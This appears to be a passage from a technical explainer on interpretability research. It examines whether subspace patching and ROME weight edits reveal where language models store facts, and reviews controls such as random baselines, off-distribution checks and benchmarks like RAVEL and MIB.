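The two groups were in contact throughout the dispute. Lange, Makelov and Nanda first made the argument in a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum. They released the preprint that November, and Makelov and colleagues also presented a version at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. In the preprint, they thank Atticus Geiger, lead author of the original DAS paper, for objecting to their framing and helping write parts of the text.

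Geiger then co-authored the January 2024 reply, in which Wu and colleagues thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on an earlier draft. They end by calling the critics' work extremely valuable but reject how the critics characterise it. In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues presented their peer-reviewed paper at ICLR in Vienna, this time with Geiger as a co-author.

He therefore co-authored papers that disagree. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion", which the ICLR paper keeps in its title. They treat an accuracy of 4 per cent as a failure to find structure, whereas the ICLR version argues that accuracy may mislead when patching a single component. The two papers are closer on overfitting, and the ICLR version also contrasts the effect with "robustly localizing a variable" that the model uses in many contexts.

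The papers show that both groups accepted the same algebra and the same measurements on the IOI task but still disagreed about what a researcher can claim from a successful patch. The order of publication doesn't show that one side persuaded the other. Researchers submit conference papers months before the conference, so Geiger may have joined the ICLR paper before the reply came out, and the sentence about overfitting may have been written by then. Co-authors also don't have to agree on every word.

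## Are rank-one edits and subspace patches the same kind of intervention?

Makelov and colleagues connect the two disputes algebraically. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP layer's down-projection W, whereas a subspace patch changes the hidden activation that W multiplies. Both add a vector to the layer's output. If an edit and a patch can add the same vector, an edit might also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. That could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeds in layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

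### The two formulas side by side

Write ROME's added matrix as abᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. For a hidden activation x, the edited layer outputs

(W + abᵀ)x = Wx + (b·x)a

We can call b the reading vector, because it determines which activations the edit responds to, and a the writing vector, because it is what the edit adds to the output. Patching x along a direction v of length 1, with the value from another activation x′, gives

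Wx + (v·x′ − v·x)Wv

In both cases, the layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and a dot product with x determines that multiple.

| | Rank-one edit | Patch along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the output | (b·x)a | (v·x′ − v·x)Wv |
| Reading and writing | Chosen separately | Both fixed by v |
| Scale | Unlimited | Limited, because v has length 1 |
| Where it applies | Every token of every prompt | One token in one run |

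The patch's change to the output expands into two terms. The first, −(v·x)Wv, is what a rank-one edit with a = Wv and b = −v would add. The second, (v·x′)Wv, does not depend on x, so it is a fixed vector when the source x′ is fixed. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is called activation steering. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes weight edits and steering with a single formula that has one term for each. By that formula, a patch with a fixed source is a rank-one edit plus a steering vector.

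A patch can move an activation along v only as far as the gap between two real activations, while an edit can add a vector of any size. Makelov and colleagues found that ordinary patches could not in practice reproduce ROME's edits. Edits can therefore reproduce patches exactly, but the reverse holds only approximately.

### From a patch to an edit

Let x_A and x_B be the hidden activations at the last subject token of two prompts. Patching from B into A along v adds this vector to the layer's output:

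d = (v·x_B − v·x_A)Wv

A rank-one edit with a = d and any b for which b·x_A = 1 has the same effect as the patch, because it adds (b·x_A)a = d at the patched token.

Many reading vectors satisfy this condition, and the best one disturbs other activations least. If we treat the activations as random with mean zero and covariance C, the total variance of what the edit adds is

‖a‖² bᵀCb

Minimising this subject to b·x_A = 1 gives Cb = λx_A for some number λ, and the constraint then fixes λ:

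b = C⁻¹x_A / (x_AᵀC⁻¹x_A)

This is ROME's formula, with x_A as the key and the patched output as the value. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that ROME's update is always the solution to this minimisation. Meng and colleagues had derived it by assuming that W stores facts as key-value pairs. The new derivation doesn't need that assumption, so the formula's success is not evidence that the layer works as a memory.

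The earlier toy layer, with W = (1, 1), outputs 6 for both the Eiffel Tower (5, 1) and the Colosseum (1, 5). Patching the first number from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower changes the activation to (1, 1) and lowers the output to 2, so d is −4.

The first number is an equal mixture of the nullspace direction (1, −1) and the rowspace direction (1, 1). The two landmarks differ only along the nullspace direction, so this patch works exactly as Makelov and colleagues describe.

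If C is the identity matrix, the matching edit has a = −4 and b = (5, 1)/26, which makes the new W about (0.23, 0.85). The table adds a third landmark, the Taj Mahal, with activation (3, 3).

| Landmark | Output before | Patch at the Eiffel Tower's token | Edit | Edit without the nullspace part of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (5, 1) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.23 |
| Taj Mahal (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
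| Colosseum (1, 5) | 6 | 6 | 4.46 | 3.23 |

The patch and the edit give the same result for the Eiffel Tower, but the edit also changes the outputs for the other landmarks. (In a real layer, C should reduce these changes.) The last column is the most informative. Before the edit, the layer's output was the same for all three landmarks. The edit makes the output depend on a difference that W had discarded. Without the nullspace part of b, the edit changes the output by the same amount for every landmark.

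The theorem applies to more than subspace patching. The proof uses only the fact that d is a change to the output at one token, so a rank-one edit can also reproduce the effect of patching the whole activation or adding an arbitrary vector. It is harder to determine whether the edit still works when it applies to every token, and this requires an experiment.

Makelov and colleagues compared the two on their 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL by converting the patch along each direction that DAS had learned into a rank-one edit. Across the layers, the edits and patches changed the answer about equally often and had similar effects on the logits. The edits' changes at other tokens therefore made little difference to the output on the edited prompt. They did not measure the effects on other facts, where the toy example suggests that edits and patches should differ most.

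### From a ROME edit to a subspace intervention

For the other direction, Makelov and colleagues drop the requirement that v have length 1 and replace the value from another prompt with zero. The intervention becomes

x → x − (v·x)v

and it adds −(v·x)Wv to the layer's output. Removing the second prompt removes the constant term, so this intervention is itself a rank-one edit, but one whose reading and writing vectors both come from v.

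If v has length L, the intervention multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 − L². A length of 1 therefore removes the component, and a length of 2 multiplies it by −3. The intervention uses no information from another run and applies at every token, as an edit does, so it is no longer patching in the usual sense.

Given a ROME edit abᵀ, the aim is to find a v that adds nearly the same vector for typical activations. To write in the right direction, Wv must be a multiple of a. Every such v has the form

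v = αW⁺a + u

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, α is a number and u is any vector in the nullspace. The first part does the writing. Since Wu = 0, u has no effect on the writing and can be chosen freely to make the reading match, so that −α(v·x) is close to b·x. The nullspace is large, which leaves a lot of room to find a good match. Makelov and colleagues choose u to minimise the variance of the difference between the two added vectors, and try several values of α.

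They tested this on GPT-2 XL with edits that gave one fact in each pair the other fact's answer. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation was close to ROME on all three of their measures:

- The rewrite scores were similar.
- The vector v lay nearly along the same line as ROME's reading vector b.
- The total variance added to the layer's output was similar.

When they removed the nullspace part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

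This drop can only come from the reading, because removing u leaves Wv unchanged. But the method itself partly creates the dependence on the nullspace. What the edit has to write fixes the rowspace part of v, so the edit has to recognise the subject mostly through u. A more direct test would remove the nullspace part of b from the ROME edit itself, as in the last column of our table. The close alignment of v and b suggests that this would also make ROME's own edits less effective, at least in these layers.

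A further limitation is that the range of layers begins just above layer 18, the layer Meng and colleagues edit in GPT-2 XL, so the close match is for layers that ROME does not normally use. This range is more relevant to explaining Hase and colleagues' result, however, because tracing effects are smaller there. The ICLR version of the paper keeps the theorem for converting patches into edits but omits this second half.

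### What this explains about Hase et al.'s result

Suppose layer 30 of GPT-2 XL contributes nothing to recalling where the Eiffel Tower is. The residual stream at "Tower" still identifies the subject, so the layer's hidden activation does too, even if W discards much of that information. Attention heads in later layers also still read from this position. These two conditions are enough for a ROME edit, because its reading vector responds to the Eiffel Tower and its writing vector adds something that later layers use to output "Rome". The edit creates a pathway from the subject's representation to those later layers, whether or not layer 30 had stored the fact.

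Makelov and colleagues propose this mechanism to explain the mismatch between localization and editing. Neither requirement depends on how much the layer normally contributes to the answer, which is roughly what causal tracing measures, so there is no reason to expect tracing to predict edit success. The mechanism also fits ROME's failure at the last layer of GPT-J, where no later attention can use the change. Unlike the idea that one layer can override the others, it explains how editing a layer with no role in recall can produce the right change for one subject and leave other subjects mostly unaffected.

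Makelov and colleagues accept that such an edit is fine for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. The illusion, in their view, is to conclude from ROME's success that the edited layer stored the fact.

However, the algebra doesn't show that a particular edit works by opening a new route. The same equations describe an edit to a layer that does store the fact, where the new vector might replace an existing contribution. This is why a successful edit is such weak evidence about storage, but the algebra can't be used to determine which layers store which facts.

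It also leaves the differences between layers unexplained. ROME's rewrite scores were near their ceiling at almost every layer of GPT-J, which fits well with an explanation in which edits can work nearly anywhere. Paraphrase scores varied much more, both between layers and between facts. Perhaps the subject's activation is more stable across wordings in some layers than in others, or perhaps more of the later layers can respond to an edit made in an earlier layer. Makelov and colleagues measured only rewrite scores and added variance, and they say a fuller evaluation would test related facts that the edit should also change.

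### Does the objection about single pairs matter here?

The objection from Wu and colleagues that a DAS direction fitted to one pair of facts will overfit does little to weaken the explanation of editing, because a ROME edit is also fitted to a single fact. Nobody expects an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome to move the Taj Mahal as well. If ROME's success is weak evidence about where a fact is stored, we would expect a working direction to be easy to find for almost any single fact at almost any layer.

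Approximating ROME with a subspace intervention avoids the objection, because it starts from ROME's edits rather than from DAS directions. Still, a good edit has to work for new wordings of the same fact. ROME averages its key over random prefixes for this purpose, whereas each DAS direction came from one pair of prompts. Testing the converted patches on paraphrases would show whether they also resemble ROME's edits in this respect.

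### MEMIT and fine-tuning

Makelov and colleagues tested only ROME, but Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch with MEMIT and fine-tuning. For a single fact, MEMIT's update at each layer is a scaled-down rank-one edit of the same form as ROME's, so the argument should apply to it too. With thousands of facts, the update combines many reading and writing vectors, so no intervention on a single direction can match it, although each fact could still use a pathway of the same kind.

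A similar argument applies to fine-tuning a down-projection. In one step of plain gradient descent, each token changes W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the hidden activation and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This matrix is rank one, and its reading vector is the whole activation, including the part in the nullspace of W. Fine-tuning can therefore also make the layer's output depend on information that previously had no effect on it. The total change is generally not rank one, because it sums over many tokens and steps, and most optimizers rescale the gradient.

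When fine-tuning changes several layers, an earlier change also alters the activations that later layers receive. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives only a first-order correspondence between weight changes and activation changes, and warns that it may fail when the changes are large. The correspondence is still useful in practice. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into rank-one edits by choosing an output direction, an input direction and a strength for each component, which are the same choices that distinguish a rank-one edit from a patch.

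### Does the old fact survive the edit?

If an edit adds a pathway and leaves the stored fact alone, blocking the pathway should bring the old answer back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this for ROME and MEMIT in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. For each model and editing method, they trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited weight matrix to zero and had to work for all edits. Training rewarded the mask for making the original answer more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original.

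They trained on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested on other edits from the same ten relations. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the new one.

| Method | Model | Entries set to zero (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 |
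| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 |

For MEMIT, the mask covered only one of the edited layers. Without a mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases.

A mask can only remove weights, so it cannot write a forgotten fact back in, and the original answers must have survived in the remaining weights. The training and test facts did share their relations and probably many of their answers, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers. But in GPT-2 XL, when the mask was applied after a ROME edit it was not trained on, the model's top prediction matched the original model's 77 per cent of the time, which would be hard to achieve by favouring common answers alone.

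Holmov and colleagues also traced where the new answer came from. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit rose from 0.13 to 4.55. The contributions of later attention layers also rose, while those of later MLP layers stayed broadly similar. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution changed less, and most of the increase came from attention in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in both models. We would expect this if the edit writes an unusually strong signal that later attention reads. A patch of unit length may well be too weak to produce such a signal.

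When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that edits need the mechanism that the mask disables. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded without that mechanism.

The results support the view that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them, which is half of the proposed explanation. They don't test the role of the nullspace, because the mask removes individual weights rather than directions. They also don't compare layers with large tracing effects to layers with small ones, the comparison most relevant to Hase and colleagues' result.

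## What evidence would show that the model uses a given location?

A successful patch or edit doesn't show that the model uses that location in ordinary runs. The same intervention might have worked almost anywhere, it might have put the model into a state that no real text produces, or the search for it might have been flexible enough to fit anything. Researchers have developed tests for each of these possibilities.

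### Would it have worked somewhere else?

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness, a broad behaviour, instead of single facts. They looked for the best possible edit at each location, because a weak editing method can fail for reasons unrelated to the location.

Wang and Veitch started from inference-time intervention (ITI), an earlier method for making a model more truthful. ITI trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then adds a vector to the outputs of the heads with the best probes as the model generates text. They applied it to Alpaca-7B using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads.

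With ITI's own vectors, those heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets of 16 heads on a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. But ITI computes its vectors from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe may also get a noisy vector. That would bias the comparison in favor of the chosen heads.

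Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit directly to make the model prefer true answers. At each layer, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

(a·o)Wb

Here o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W maps them to the residual stream, and a and b are learned. The edit is rank-one; it reads along a and writes in the direction Wb. It is confined to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

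The unrestricted edit brought the model close to the maximum scores for truthfulness and informativeness. An edit confined to the 16 chosen heads did about as well, but so did edits confined to many of the random sets. Of 24 edits that each changed a single random head, five did as well as the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates given answers instead of writing its own.

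A successful edit to one head is weak evidence that the model uses that head for truthfulness. Suppose the best edit always succeeds at a head the model uses for truthfulness, and succeeds at 5 in 24 of the others. A success then multiplies the odds that the model uses the head by 24/5 = 4.8. If only one of the 1,024 heads were responsible, the odds for any given head would rise from 1:1,023 to about 1:213. For sets of 16 heads, edits to random sets succeed so often that the multiplier is much closer to 1.

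However, the edits are less local than the term "single-head" suggests. The restriction applies only to b, which determines what the edit writes. The vector a still reads from all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can depend on what any of them computes. Location also made some difference, since 19 of the 24 heads did worse.

Wang and Veitch use a counterexample to argue that a successful edit alone cannot establish localization for any behaviour. That seems right, but a successful edit can still count as evidence if such edits rarely succeed at other locations. Researchers can measure how often they do, and should report it.

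*MIB* makes this kind of comparison for circuits, the sets of connections that perform a task. A circuit scores 0 if it behaves like the full model. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75, while circuits from the best method, which patches each connection in turn, scored 0.02.

*MIB* also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, the same method had a 28 per cent chance of ranking a true connection above a false one, compared with 44 per cent for random scores. One possible reason is that patching connections separately misses those that matter only in combination. The method also ran on fewer examples because it is slow. The method that best reproduces a model's behaviour in one case can fail to find the true mechanism in another.

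### Did the model stay within its normal range?

A patch combines activations from two runs, and the result may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, some results will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates. The paper also measured shifts away from the natural activations in practice for three common methods, including DAS.

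Many of these shifts are harmless. Some are along a direction that has no effect on later computation. Others change the size of a quantity when only its sign affects later layers. Changing such a quantity from 2 to 5 may create a combination of values that the model has never produced, but the model's behaviour stays the same. Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. If a shift changes a middle layer's output and a later layer cancels that change, the shift doesn't undermine a claim about the final answer, but it could undermine a claim about the middle layer.

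The same paper gives an example of a harmful shift. A small network receives an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) and computes three hidden units:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A unit outputs zero if its formula gives a negative number. The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations. To change the answer from B to A, we add the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

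| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The shift produces the intended answer both times. For the first B, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. For the second B, it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A. Both count as successes when measured by accuracy, although only the second uses a unit that is ever active without the patch.

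The paper proposes moving a patched activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by the natural A activations, and notes that this removes the suspicious effect. By our calculation, it also removes the other effect, because the nearest point in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural A activations, where the network outputs "B". This check can therefore reject patches that work through a normal route, since an average of natural activations is not always a natural activation.

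Another option is to penalize unusual activations while training DAS. The paper's penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the shifts without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments with smaller shifts also worked better on classes outside the training set. According to the paper, smaller shifts make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

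Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the size of a shift is a useful warning that a patch succeeded for the wrong reason. Nobody knows which patches do so in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway activates only above a threshold set slightly higher than any value the experiment's prompts produce, so the prompts alone never activate it, but a patch can. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful patches had depended on them. The two main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its noun and choosing between "he" and "she".

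Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by how often it ranks a success that needed a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Distance from the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, below chance, and at most 0.62 on either task. They suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking shifts change the answer, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs larger ones.

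A test of what happens after the patch did better:

1. Record the normal range of each later MLP neuron at the last token, using ordinary runs that give the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, but hold every one of these neurons within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Versions that also measure combinations of neurons reached 0.85 in some cases but stayed near chance in others.

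DAS also used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on out-of-range pathways. On the verb task in GPT-2 Small, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 Small, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent.

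These results show that DAS will use a shortcut if there is one, but not how often real models contain one. In the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches of the usual kinds, including DAS, relied on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the out-of-range cases but at most 2.6 per cent of those that kept each neuron in range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention.

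Liu and Chen found one exception when they barred DAS from using both the direction it had previously learned and the activations' main direction of variation. DAS still succeeded 154 times on the verb task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, and 49 of those successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Because this model has no planted pathways, nobody can confirm that these successes worked through the wrong mechanism, but the result is a reason to be careful when a search succeeds after the obvious directions have been excluded.

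### How much freedom did the search have?

DAS only rotates the activation space, but causal abstraction would also allow maps that bend it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no limit on the map, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes the following:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
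- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can send every combination of patched values to an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

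In experiments, such maps even worked on networks that could not do the task. The experiments used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the target variable was which of the two names is repeated. An eight-layer nonlinear map had near-perfect IIA throughout the largest model's training, including before the first step, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps had near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

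The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training set. New data can therefore expose a lookup table, but only if they differ from the training data in the right way.

Requiring the map to be linear rules out such lookup tables, but it may also miss features that a model stores nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on *MIB*, reports that nonlinear methods were substantially better at locating variables. This could be because models have nonlinear features or because the maps computed more of the result themselves. Training the same map on an untrained copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations. A linear map is also not enough to show that the model uses a location, since the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 Small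 was linear.

Researchers can also limit their search to locations such as the residual stream, which is a bottleneck at each token position. A feature must be in the stream to reach later layers from that position.

Apart from routes through other positions, the remaining gap is that later layers may process a patched activation unusually. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, and DAS still found the pathways they had planted later in the model.

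### Does it generalise, and does it change only the intended feature?

If a subspace holds the continent of a city, patching it from Tokyo into Paris should change the model's answer for Paris's continent to Asia, while its answer for the language spoken in Paris should still be French. The patch should also work for cities outside the training set. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around these requirements, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes.

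The benchmark's final score is the average of two scores, Cause and Iso. Cause is the share of patches that change the intended attribute to the other entity's value, and Iso is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. One version of the test holds out entities and the other holds out prompt templates. Huang and colleagues tested methods on Llama2-7B, in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.

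| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table should include a patch that does nothing as a baseline. The test generally uses facts that the model already gets right, so this patch would score about 0 per cent for Cause and 100 for Iso, an average of 50. Ordinary DAS beats that by only 6.5 points on new entities, and several methods score below it. Huang and colleagues also report each method's results from the layer with the best test score, which probably makes all the figures a little too high.

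DAS lost points mainly by changing attributes it should have preserved. A subspace trained to change a city's continent also changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time. Training DAS to change one attribute and preserve the others (the last row of the table) greatly reduced these side effects. But no supervised method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The model may store these together, in which case a claim to have found "the country subspace" would be too specific.

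*MIB* tests DAS on variables in a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice science questions, one hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right choice, then looks up the letter there. Some test prompts change both the position and the letters. Patching the position should then produce a different answer from patching the letter, so a subspace that mixes the two will score lower. The next table gives DAS's IIA, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

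| Variable | Gemma-2 2B (%) | Llama-3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Letter of the right choice | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Whether to carry the one in addition | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

In the last row, researchers used DAS to look for the carry-the-one rule that children learn for sums such as 17 + 25, and it largely failed to find it in Gemma. Either the model adds in some other way or DAS missed the variable. The low score still shows that DAS can fail when researchers test it on a proper range of examples. Other methods sometimes did better than DAS at the best layer. For example, simply selecting neurons scored 99 per cent for the letter in Gemma.

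Good scores on benchmarks like these show that a subspace controls one feature across many examples, but they still only measure the effects of patching. Even patching the misleading direction in MLP layer 8 had some effect on unseen names.

### Would the method have found something in a random network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes a similar control, which is to run the entire method on networks that can't contain the mechanism and see how often it gives equally good results.

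Suppose we repeat the analysis on B randomised networks, and k of them score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, so the control need not take much compute. If the researcher searched every layer and reported the best one, they should do the same for each random network.

The control can change the conclusion. Probes on BERT's activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The control measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer that does no better than the random copies may still contain the information. The words themselves carry much of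 it, and some survives a pass through random layers.

What to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising the whole model tests whether the method needs a trained model at all. Randomising one layer tests whether the result depends on what that layer has learned, which is closer to a localization claim. The random-weights check on MLP layer 8 randomised only that layer. The random layer had a larger effect than the real one, so counting it as a single draw gives p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1.

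A low p-value still doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units, A and B, copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we set B to zero, A alone reproduces the output on every input, and B does the same if we set A to zero. Someone who tests only A this way might conclude that it is the whole mechanism.

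A patch can show that the other unit, B, plays a part, because setting B to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1. The paper recommends reporting every explanation consistent with the data, not just the one the method returned. In this example we knew which patches to try, but in a large model most of the difficulty is in finding them.

### The tests applied to one claim

One example is the claim that GPT-2 Small uses a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token, to carry the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. Makelov and colleagues found this direction with DAS and considered it genuine.

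Comparison with nearby locations supports Wu and colleagues' result. The accuracies they measured within layer 8 matched the known circuit, which we wouldn't expect if a direction could work at any location. A fuller comparison would cover other layers and token positions with the same training budget.

The evidence on normal activations is incomplete. Liu and Chen included the IOI task in their tests of unmodified GPT-2 Small, and only 0.3 per cent of successful DAS patches relied on out-of-range MLP neurons. But their check doesn't cover the attention heads that read the position signal. Testing these would require holding the name movers' queries and attention weights within their normal ranges and seeing whether the patch still works.

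The search had little freedom because it was limited to a single linear direction in a bottleneck. A shortcut found by the optimiser would also be unlikely to match the gradient direction so closely. The gradient shows only what affects the name movers, but the output of the S-inhibition heads suggests that the signal is also present on ordinary prompts.

The direction passed its test on held-out data, but nobody seems to have tested it for side effects in the style of *RAVEL*. One could patch it between sentences with different names, objects and places. The model should switch to the other name in the sentence that receives the patch, and never to a name from the sentence that supplied it.

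*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports the closest result to a random control. It found that linear maps for almost the same variable worked well only after a Pythia model had been trained. A more direct test would be to repeat the search in GPT-2 Small with random weights in layers 7 and 8. If DAS found an equally strong direction there, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

All of these tests insert a different signal, but a claim about ordinary use can also be tested by removing the signal. On ordinary prompts, one could set the component along this direction to its average over both name orders, which keeps it at a fairly typical value but removes the information about position. If the model relies on the direction, its preference for the right name should shrink. If the preference hardly changes, the model either has a backup or was not using the direction, and one would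 have to remove the likely backups as well to find out which.
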